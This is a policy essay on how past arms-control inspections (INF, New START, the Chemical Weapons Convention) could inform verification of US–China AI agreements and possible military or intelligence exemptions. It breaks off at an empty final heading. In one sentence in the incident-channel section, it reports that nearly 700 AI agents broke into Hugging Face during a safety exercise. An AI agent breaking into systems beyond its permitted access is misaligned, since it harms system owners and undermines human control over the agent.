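The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three nuclear warheads, but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one warhead. The same factory produced both missiles, and their first stages were virtually identical. Brookings reports that this problem emerged only in the last weeks of the talks and would have prevented the treaty if the negotiators had found no way to handle it.

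The Soviet Union also planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. Inspectors who visited one would find sealed canisters on trucks and have to take the host's word for what was inside. Opening every canister would settle the matter, but would also expose a strategic missile that the treaty did not cover. The two sides agreed to count neutrons, which escape from the nuclear material in a warhead and pass through the canister wall. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* sets out the method:

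1. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured canisters at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base, with Soviet escorts confirming the results. These readings became the benchmark.
2. At a converted base, inspectors set up the detector outside each canister. Both sides recorded the data.
3. If a reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the missile counted as permitted. If it differed by more, the host had to open the canister.
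4. Whatever the readings, inspectors could pick one canister at random and have it opened.

The detector measured the strength of the neutron radiation outside the canister, which was enough to tell one warhead from three but did not show a warhead's shape or how its parts fitted together. The 50% margin also limited what inspectors could learn, since a coarse test reveals less than a precise one. In principle a Soviet unit could have passed the test by taking two warheads off an SS-20, but the random opening made that risky. The treaty's other checks relied on looking, measuring and weighing. A Sandia National Laboratories paper, *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, notes that the neutron test was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with nuclear components.

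The factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, needed a different solution because the Americans had to be sure that nobody was shipping an SS-20 inside a slightly larger SS-25 (The Moscow Times, 2012). Up to 30 inspectors could watch the gates around the clock, but they had no right to roam the workshops. They could weigh and measure any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, take images through canister walls, and look inside canisters eight times a year.

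A Soviet team similarly monitored a plant in Magna, Utah, that had produced the American Pershing II missile. The United States had no factory comparable to Votkinsk, so the treaty provided for monitoring at an agreed former missile plant. There was much less to find at Magna, and the main purpose of monitoring it was to make the arrangement equal.

### Washington's second thoughts

In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections at "any time and place", which was more access than it finally wanted. According to declassified records from the National Security Archive (2019), Moscow's acceptance surprised the Americans. In April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a more extensive verification system than the United States was prepared for.

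In August the United States dropped the stationing of inspectors at missile factories from its own verification plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. A spokeswoman said that a total ban was simpler to verify than a limit of 100 warheads, because even one missile would be a violation. This argument was sound, but it was probably not the only reason. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Glasnost Watch and more* reported that Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, said the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American production plants was dividing the US intelligence community.

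Negotiators revived factory monitoring because of the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and the Americans had to offer something in return. The Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* reported that Soviet inspectors might get to monitor an American plant that made a missile the treaty didn't cover. The final text instead named a plant in Magna, Utah.

Brookings attributes the agreement's success to several causes, including Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West and NATO's deployment of its own missiles in Europe. The inspection rules alone do not explain it, since missiles were just as easy to count in 1981, when the talks began, as in 1987. Good rules let the two governments carry out a decision they had reached for other reasons.

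The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, after 13 years. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty ended in August 2019 after the United States withdrew. Inspections had stopped years before the accusation, so the treaty's collapse is weak evidence against inspections.

### New START and how its inspections stopped

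New START, in force between the United States and Russia from February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. This made the inspectors' job harder than under the INF Treaty, because a warhead on a missile was lawful unless it put the total over the limit.

Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make 18 inspections a year. Ten were for bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight were for places that held only undeployed equipment. At a missile base, the host declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The host then opened the missile's front section, and the inspectors counted the warheads under their covers.

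When the host declared that an object was not nuclear, inspectors could measure it with neutron detectors that Sandia had originally designed to tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s. Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* reports that Russia examined a newer model for 30 days before approving it. An inspected state has good reason to be this careful, because a detector could be used for spying if it secretly recorded more than the treaty allowed.

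The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, when the United States wanted to resume them, Russia withdrew all of its facilities from inspection. It argued that sanctions and travel restrictions put its inspectors at a disadvantage, and it cited a clause on temporary exemptions in the treaty's protocol. The United States found Russia in breach in January 2023, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty the next month. New START expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

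Even a treaty built around inspecting military sites contained a small exemption, and Russia applied it to every site it had. A limit on the number of sites or the length of the exemption would have made the clause harder to use this way, although Russia could still have suspended the treaty.

The *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a trial inspection at a former military site in Switzerland. The imagined agreement required states to remove all nuclear weapons from certain storage sites, and the inspectors had to confirm that the objects they found were not nuclear. UNIDIR modelled the procedures partly on those of the New START treaty.

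### The Chemical Weapons Convention and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, has no military exemption. It bans chemical weapons and requires states to destroy those they have. Armies may still keep small amounts of toxic agent to test gas masks and other protection, but they have to declare the laboratory that makes it, and inspectors visit it.

Most inspections are routine. Staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the sites that states have declared, including army depots and commercial chemical plants. They also monitored the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of these agents in July 2023 at an army depot in Kentucky.

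Challenge inspections are for suspected cheating. Any party can ask for one at any place in another party's territory, declared or not, and the convention gives the other party no right to refuse. What it gives instead is managed access. The convention's Verification Annex lays down the procedure:

1. The state that suspects a violation sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council. The council can stop a frivolous or abusive request within 12 hours, but only by a three-quarters majority of all its members.
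2. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands.
3. Within 12 hours of the landing, the host starts recording all vehicles that leave the site. It may propose a different boundary from the one requested, but its version should include the whole of the requested area.
4. The team and the host negotiate what the inspectors will see. The host may remove papers, shroud equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to whether particular listed chemicals are present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random, or let only individual inspectors into a sensitive room.
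5. Access has to begin within 108 hours of the landing. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours.
6. If the host has hidden something or closed a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that this has nothing to do with the suspected violation.

The last step is the main difference from a national-security exemption. The host can keep its secret but must still address the suspicion, perhaps by opening part of a shrouded machine or letting inspectors sample its surface.

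Managed access also delays inspection by up to five days, because the host gets 12 hours' notice and can then take up to 108 hours to let inspectors in. This delay is tolerable for nerve agent, since chemical residues can survive a five-day clean-up, but it would be a serious flaw if the evidence were easier to erase.

### The President's power to refuse

The United States added its own exemption in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which Congress passed in October 1998, a year and a half after the Senate approved the treaty. Section 307 lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility in the country if the President determines that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States".

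Section 307 is a broad, self-judging exemption. It covers both routine and challenge inspections, and a possible threat is enough to invoke it. It has no equivalent of the three categories that limit the GATT's security exception.

The President's power to refuse an inspection under Section 307 exists only in American law. A refusal would still break the convention, and the other parties could take the matter to the OPCW's annual conference or, in a grave case, to the UN Security Council. But other parliaments can pass the same provision, and the United States would find it hard to object if another government used it. No President is publicly known to have used the power.

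As far as the public record shows, no state has requested a challenge inspection, though there have been occasions for one. In 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. In March 2018 somebody poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Britain asked the OPCW to identify the chemical but did not ask it to inspect any Russian laboratory. In Syria, the OPCW investigated reported chemical attacks through special fact-finding missions rather than challenge inspections.

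Governments may avoid requesting challenge inspections because a request is a public accusation. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps after a five-day clean-up, the accuser is embarrassed and the suspected state appears innocent. A request could also reveal how the accuser's intelligence services learned about the site, or provoke a challenge in return. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure this. The OPCW has never used managed access at a hostile state's secret military site, although it has practised the procedure in exercises.

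### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how much access to allow inspectors under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect tests in the air from far away, but seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites.

In talks on a nuclear test ban, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording. Daley, a Canadian university's chief AI officer, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of technical analysis. American opponents of a ban could point out that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavern weakens its seismic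 signal. This was true, but its usefulness to a cheater depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction.

The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to carry out more than a thousand of them. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public most, but it hardly slowed the development of new warheads because testing moved underground.

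In 1963 the Soviet Union refused to accept more than three inspections a year, but in 1987 it accepted 20 a year and a permanent American post at one of its main missile factories. Although it still had reasons for secrecy, its government had changed and saw more value in an agreement.

### Which of these conditions AI shares

Countable objects, reciprocity, narrow measurements and a clear prohibition made military inspections easier to accept. AI involves some countable objects, and governments could make inspections reciprocal if they chose to. But AI so far lacks narrow measurements, and any prohibition would be less clear.

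Inspectors can count AI chips, as they can missiles and canisters. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes compute as detectable and quantifiable because large training runs need buildings full of hardware and a great deal of electricity. But while the mere presence of an SS-20 missile was a violation, a full data centre may be used for something other than AI training, such as weather forecasting. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over several sites, which would make chip counts less reliable.

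Reciprocity depends on governments, and the United States and China could agree on equal inspection quotas, as Washington and Moscow did. But even with equal quotas, one side could still reveal more than the other. In 1987, American intelligence agencies worried about what the Soviets would learn in return, and a country that believed it was ahead in AI would have the same worry. Daley points out that a leading country that expects its advantage to last has little reason to join an agreement at all.

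The biggest gap is in measurement. Inspectors could use the neutron detector to answer one question while learning little else. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, write that AI has no comparable physical test for whether a system will cause harm. There has been some progress on the more modest aim of testing how somebody is using the chips. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. But the operators were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to disguise their work. Meters built into the chips might work better, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to get into wide enough use.

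Even a narrow measurement of computing may come to reveal more than intended. A neutron reading from 1989 gave the Americans roughly the information it was meant to give and has not become more revealing since. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is, especially once better AI analyses the stored data. He wants monitoring channels that separate the compliance result from all other information and let the inspected state check that they do. He admits that whether this would work against a hostile government is conjecture. The chemical inspectors' methods are also hard to apply to data centres. Logging off the computers protects a factory's secrets during a search for nerve agent, but inspectors at a data centre need to examine the computers themselves.

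A prohibition on AI training would be less clear than the ban on the SS-20. The simplest rule would forbid undeclared training runs above a certain number of FLOP, which resembles New START's cap more than the INF ban because the same chips may lawfully do any amount of smaller work. Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, and Ansari describes how a company can use a large model to train a smaller one that stays under a threshold. A missile with a range of 5,000 km remains as dangerous ten years after signature, but the parties to an AI agreement would have to keep revising their limit, and each revision would reopen the argument about how much inspectors need to see.

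## Whether the United States and China would demand exemptions for AI

An agreement to limit frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China. Both would almost certainly ask to exempt some military and intelligence work, as they have done in most of the AI rules they have written so far. It is much less certain that either would insist on exempting its largest training runs.

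### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, try to explain why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, even though they could usually reach the same balance of power at lower cost than through an arms race. They argue that the main obstacle is the transparency-security tradeoff: if monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating would also give the inspecting side a large military advantage, the rivals cannot reach a deal. They consider the standard explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect its arms.

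Their model has two states: A, which monitors, and B, which might arm. In each period B can invest in arms at a cost *k*. With probability λ the investment succeeds and everyone sees the result. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability τ. This probability is low when A has only its own spies and satellites, and higher when B admits inspectors. A deal without inspectors can hold if

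δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

*S* is the total value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war. *W* is what B could expect to get once armed, *V* is what B gets if the deal collapses, and δ discounts the future slightly. The left side is the most B can lose, on average, if A cheats. The right side is what B expects to gain.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *S* is 20, that arming successfully would be worth 60 more to B than a collapsed deal, that each attempt lowers B's payoff by 1, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. Leaving out the discount, B expects to gain 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5 by cheating. If A detects one failed attempt in ten, the probability that the cheating is discovered is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19, so B expects to lose only 0.19 × 20 = 3.8 and therefore cheats. The deal holds only if A detects at least 17% of failed attempts. If the value of arming successfully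 doubles to 120 and nothing else changes, A has to detect 50%.

A government that believes a secret AI training run could give it a decisive lead will be strongly tempted to cheat, so its rival needs a high chance of detecting the run. If satellites and spies can't provide that, the rival will ask for inspectors, and the tradeoff between verification and secrecy becomes the obstacle to an agreement.

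Coe and Vaynman support the theory with three cases that together account for almost 40% of all global arming in the past two centuries. Two of the cases are directly relevant to exemptions.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so spies and newspapers were enough to check the limits. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so checking limits on aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain opposed such inspections because they would have shown how far its military stocks had run down, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany, might then have stopped believing it.

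Coe and Vaynman use this case to explain why no broader agreement emerged, but it also suggests that severe secrecy problems need not prevent every agreement. The naval powers signed a treaty covering only what everyone could see, which had much the same effect as exempting the rest. The British example also shows that a state may want secrecy to hide weakness, so a country behind in AI could have as much reason as the leader to refuse inspectors.

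The other case is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors to protect his regime. The office responsible for concealing Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people on earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was still hiding weapons. An intelligence agency that trained its own AI models could pose a similar problem, because the people who could explain its computing might also know whom it was spying on. If it turned inspectors away, rivals might wrongly conclude that it was running a forbidden project.

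The theory explains domestic politics less well. Other scholars consider domestic politics the main obstacle to arms control, and Coe and Vaynman reply that it is an obstacle only because inspections are so risky. Their account of the 1987 missile treaty fits this reply poorly. Inspection procedures had become safer by then, but Soviet leaders had also decided that their military's objections had more to do with hiding bureaucratic excess and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. Some of the secrecy had therefore served the military more than the country. Agencies could seek an AI exemption for the same reason, and a political leader who recognised this could overrule them.

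### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to explain why inspections are riskier for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much damage monitoring could do. They classified 24 military technologies, some of which moved between categories over time, and compared the results with the record of arms control.

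| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range ballistic missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: agreements that relied on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Production of nuclear material, chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections of a narrow set of activities | Modern drones, cyber weapons, space weapons: almost no agreements |

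Anti-satellite weapons are the clearest example of the bottom-right category, called the "dead zone". In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a complete ban would be impossible to verify, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that the disclosures needed for inspection could create an unacceptable risk. Three years later it accepted Soviet inspectors at its missile bases, so general hostility to inspections does not explain its position on anti-satellite weapons.

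Countries can accept nuclear inspections more easily because nuclear technology has few uses. Inspectors need close access to an enrichment plant, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West Germany objected to inspections in 1967, its officials feared industrial espionage but mentioned no risk to military secrets outside the nuclear programme.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and conclude that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". An inspector probably could not tell military systems from civilian ones without examining their internal workings, and a state that allowed this would risk exposing every other system built on the same technology.

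Frontier AI meets most of the criteria for low distinguishability between military and civilian uses. A military training run uses the same chips and much the same methods as a commercial one. Conversion to military use is fast because an army can copy a finished model without building anything. Military and commercial deployments differ more, because armed forces run sensitive systems on closed networks, but foreign observers can see little of those networks.

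How integrated AI is depends on whether one considers its use or the training of the largest models. Millions of people and many government offices use AI, and each extra use costs little. Training a frontier model is expensive, and only a few organisations do it, at a limited number of large sites. Vaynman and Volpe classified only one costly stage of nuclear technology, the capacity to produce material for bombs. If one treats frontier training as the equivalent stage for AI, AI moves some way towards the nuclear category, where states have accepted intrusive inspections.

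The theory applies only partly to AI. A uranium plant is separate from the rest of a country's armed forces, whereas a large data centre may train a model in one hall while serving banks, hospitals and ministries from another. An inspector checking the training could learn about all of them. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect exemptions for the military use of AI, but weaker reason to expect them for training.

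Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states in the dead zone should agree on behaviour instead of capabilities. A state can often see the effects of what its rival does without inspecting the technology behind it, but it can respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable when a drone strays across a border, but it would be a poor way to control a model whose first serious misuse could be catastrophic.

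### What both governments leave out of their own rules

American presidents of both parties have exempted national-security AI from their general rules for government AI. Donald Trump's December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies did not apply to defence or national-security systems. The Biden administration's March 2024 rules for agencies excluded AI that forms part of a national-security system, and the Trump administration kept that exclusion when it replaced the rules in April 2025. In arms control, the United States similarly withheld nuclear sites with direct national security significance from inspectors and gave its President the power to refuse chemical-weapons inspections.

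Separate rules for national-security AI can still be strict. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a memorandum and a framework for AI in national-security agencies. The framework banned certain uses, including any that would remove humans from the process by which a president decides to use nuclear weapons. American officials evidently thought they could set rules for secret AI as long as people inside the government enforced them. This suggests that the United States would resist foreign inspection of its military AI more than it would resist limits on what that AI may do.

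China's laws make a similar distinction. The 2021 Data Security Law leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that the military trains and uses only internally.

In diplomacy, China has been more willing to discuss military AI. In a position paper submitted to a United Nations weapons conference in December 2021, it urged states, above all the major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapons under human control. China's most ambitious institutional proposal, the World AI Cooperation Organization that Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025, is meant to coordinate rules and share the technology with developing countries. Neither initiative would require the Chinese military to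 accept inspections or disclose information.

The army also has its own reasons for secrecy. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). It would therefore not want rivals to know how fast it is or what slows it down.

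Domestic exclusions are only moderate evidence of what either state would demand in a treaty. A government that applies civilian rules to its own army gets nothing from a rival in return, whereas under a treaty it could get access to the rival's programme.

### The non-military limit at the United Nations

Both states have supported UN texts that exclude military AI. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese-led one on helping countries build AI capacity. Each applies only to the "non-military domain". When the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance in August 2025, it limited both to the same domain.

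Part of the explanation is that the UN leaves weapons to its disarmament bodies. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on AI in the military domain, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The limit therefore doesn't show that Washington or Beijing refuses to discuss military AI anywhere.

Both states can easily accept a non-military mandate, and an international AI agreement that grew out of these bodies would probably have the same limit. That limit would not give the two states all the protection they want, because many intelligence agencies are civilian and the word "non-military" does not clearly exclude their work. Governments that wanted to protect those agencies would have to ask for a broader exemption, as EU governments did when they added a national-security exclusion to an AI Act draft that had excluded only military purposes.

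### What the two presidents have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the best evidence that the United States and China would not demand a blanket exemption for military AI, because it covered the most sensitive military decision either country could make.

The United States and China took the next step at a White House meeting in September 2026. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the American account of the meeting announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which used the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Chinese account was less specific, saying that the countries could continue their dialogue and that AI must stay under human control. According to *U.S.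 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

The published agenda is mostly civilian. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to warn each other quickly about serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes his speech and includes no separate item on military AI.

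Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He presented this as one of the trip's main achievements and said that competition over AI would not affect it.

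There are reasons to treat this understanding cautiously. VOA points out that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. In the remarks published by China's state news agency and quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control but did not mention armed forces. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

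Bessent's wording is also loose. It does not define a "major" action, and an officer approving a machine's recommendation in seconds would still count as human involvement. Liao warned that unless the two countries specify which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

None of these agreements includes verification. War on the Rocks describes the dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding between rivals) rather than arms control. A promise about human control reveals no secrets if nobody checks it, so neither side needed an exemption to make it. The agreements show that both governments will accept a rule about military AI, but they provide almost no evidence that either would accept verification of its compliance.

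The incident channel could be a little more demanding. The American proposal before the September summit was for notification of national-security incidents involving AI. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes several specialists on what that might include:

- Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group gave the example of an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise.
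- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separated accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks. She said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

Triolo added that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. If those systems covered only companies, incidents inside an army or intelligence agency would not be reported through the channel, and military and intelligence AI would be exempt in practice even though the two states had not negotiated an exemption.

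Even talks carry some of the risk that Coe and Vaynman describe. Bessent said before the September summit that the aim was more transparency between the world's top two AI powers. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have argued that safety talks give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument for an American audience, but it gives Beijing a reason to disclose as little as possible.

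### Weapons, intelligence and training for the state

People who discuss a "military exemption" often treat three demands as one. A government could ask to exempt its AI weapons, its intelligence agencies' use of AI, or the frontier models it trains for itself. These involve different secrets, and a government could give up one exemption while keeping another.

Both states would almost certainly demand an exemption for weapons, at least from inspection. An inspector who examined the software in a missile or drone could learn how it finds targets, and so how an enemy might fool it. The inspector might also learn the weaknesses of other weapons that use the same software. The exemption would do fairly little harm to an agreement about frontier training, because inspectors could check large training runs without opening a missile. It would do more harm to an agreement to limit autonomous weapons,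 because it would cover the weapons that the agreement was meant to control.

The two governments might still accept weapons rules that outsiders could check by observing the weapons' effects, such as a ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems. Even then, it might be hard to prove afterwards that a machine had acted alone. Liao expects deadly mistakes to recur until "a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Such an accident seems the most likely reason either military would accept closer checks on its weapons.

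An exemption for intelligence use is about as certain, and it would be the hardest to remove. Governments sometimes benefit from revealing their military power, since an enemy that knows about a missile may be deterred by it. An intelligence agency gains much less from openness. Its questions to an AI system reveal whom it is watching, and its data reveal what it has intercepted. Iraq's experience would warn any government against opening such an agency to inspectors.

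Neither Washington nor Beijing has a strong reason to press the other about how its intelligence agencies use AI. Each assumes that the other spies, and learning how a rival sorts intercepted messages would not show whether it was building a dangerous model. An agreement could leave such uses alone as long as it still covered the computing that might hide a large training run. If negotiators instead exempted everything an intelligence agency does, the agency could train a frontier model under that exemption.

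Both governments would probably also demand an exemption for frontier training done for the state, but they would be more willing to bargain over it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would want to keep secret their classified training data, the model's purpose, and how much computing power they have. Bessent says that China is probably many years behind in chips. American officials have an interest in saying so, but if the Chinese government privately agreed, it could be as reluctant to reveal its stocks as Britain was in the 1930s.

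However, much of what makes a state's model secret is added late in its development. A developer first trains a general model on enormous amounts of mostly unclassified text and other data, and can then adapt it to secret tasks with far less computing. A government could therefore declare the large training run and keep the adaptation secret. If it buys its models from companies that also sell to the public, the agreement would already cover the large run, leaving little for an exemption to protect.

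This exemption would become harder to negotiate away if either government moved frontier development into a secret state programme, because officials would then have people, sites and budgets to defend. Negotiators would probably face weaker demands for the exemption if they reached an agreement while companies still train the largest models.

### Fear of a secret project

A government that feared a rival's secret training project would have a reason to give up its own exemption, because it could not expect to inspect the rival while refusing inspection itself. But the same fear could make it want a secret project of its own.

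In Coe and Vaynman's inequality, a deal becomes harder if frontier AI looks more decisive, because each side gains more by cheating. It becomes easier if the race also looks more dangerous, because both sides gain more by avoiding it. When both changes happen together, much depends on the chance of detection. Officials who believed that inspectors could find a secret project would have good reason to trade away the exemption, while those who doubted it would probably keep the exemption in case the other side cheated.

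A country would be less interested in such a trade if it had a large lead or a strong hope of catching up. Chris McGuire, a former American national-security official, thinks that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He also said that the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate. Vaynman and Volpe observed in 2023 that China seemed unwilling to consider arms control until it had caught up with the United States. If these assessments are right, China would be more likely to trade away an exemption once it had caught up or had decided that it never would.

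Coe and Vaynman suggest an outside inspectorate that would have full access but reveal only whether a state was complying. This could help, but both states would have to trust the inspectorate to be impartial and not to share what it learned with the other side, which would be difficult for two governments that accuse each other of espionage.

Leaders can also change position quickly. During the Shenzhen trip, Trump declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. On 20 November, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he had previously insisted regulation would help China win the AI race, and that he had recently replaced the White House's cyber director because of growing technology outages.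 He gave no details of the guardrails, so the announcement is poor evidence of what the United States would accept. Still, it suggests that Trump objects less to limits he negotiates with Xi than to limits set by an international body.

The two governments would most likely begin by asking for all three exemptions, since they lose nothing by making a broad request at the start of a negotiation. Any agreement that either signed would probably still exempt weapons and intelligence use from inspection. They might drop the demand to exempt training for the state if each feared that the other had a secret project and believed that a narrow check could find it.

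## How much an exemption would weaken AI verification

If the United States and China exempted state work from an AI agreement, the harm would depend on the agreement's purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could exempt five military programmes without much harm because it aimed to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. An exemption for state work would do very different amounts of damage to an AI agreement that set common safety standards for commercial models, one that required advance warning of large training runs, and one that capped frontier training.

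Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verification of rules on large-scale AI into four checks:

- that a state really did the training and other work it declares
- that the declared models, data and code comply with the rules
- that known data centres do no large-scale work beyond what their owners declare
- that there are no undeclared clusters big enough for a violation

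A state that wants to cheat will try to get past the weakest check, so a verification system is only about as good as that check. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of forbidden training runs at civilian sites, while foreign spies would catch 10% of those at exempt sites. A cheating government would use an exempt site and face a 10% risk of being caught, however good the civilian inspections were.

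Not every agreement needs all four checks, though. An exemption mainly weakens the search for undeclared work and clusters, and some rules hardly depend on that search.

### Safety standards for commercial models

In 2023, for example, Trager and colleagues proposed a civilian regime in which an International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies, by checking whether each country's regulators held developers to an agreed minimum standard. Member states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could refuse to sell them AI chips. The model comes partly from aviation, where the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls short of international standards.

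An exemption would only slightly weaken this kind of agreement. To check whether a commercial chatbot passed its safety tests, a regulator needs the chatbot and the test results, but doesn't need to know what AI the army is running. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can skip or simplify some checks when the claim being verified is narrow. Enforcement works through trade, so it would have little effect on military models even without an exemption, because armies rarely export them.

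The exemption leaves accidents with military AI outside the agreement. Trager and colleagues expected competition between armed forces to be much fiercer than competition between companies, and states that are behind to be the most tempted to cut corners. A country could test all its commercial models properly and still lose control of an untested military one. An agreement on product safety would still have achieved its purpose, but the public might reasonably have expected more from it.

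### Advance warning of large training runs

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Computing providers would confirm the notice before giving developers access. Other governments could then see who was training frontier models and where.

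If the rule covered everyone, the absence of a notice would mean that either nobody was starting a large training run or somebody was breaking the agreement. With an exemption, it could also mean that an army or intelligence agency was lawfully training a large model. A government that distrusts its rival will probably assume the worst, which defeats much of the purpose of a warning system.

How much an exemption would weaken verification depends on who trains the largest models. If companies carry out 19 of the 20 largest training runs in a year and only the other run is exempt, the system still gives warning of 95% of them. But that percentage is misleading if the exempt run is the one other governments fear most.

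The supplier's check would also fail at exempt sites. It works best when a developer rents its computing power, because the supplier can refuse to start a run without a notice. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. An army with its own data centre has no outside supplier to refuse a run, and the exemption would keep out anyone else who might check.

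Verification would keep some of its value if the state still had to tell other governments that a large run was coming, even without saying where or for what. A complete exemption would remove this requirement too.

### A cap on frontier training

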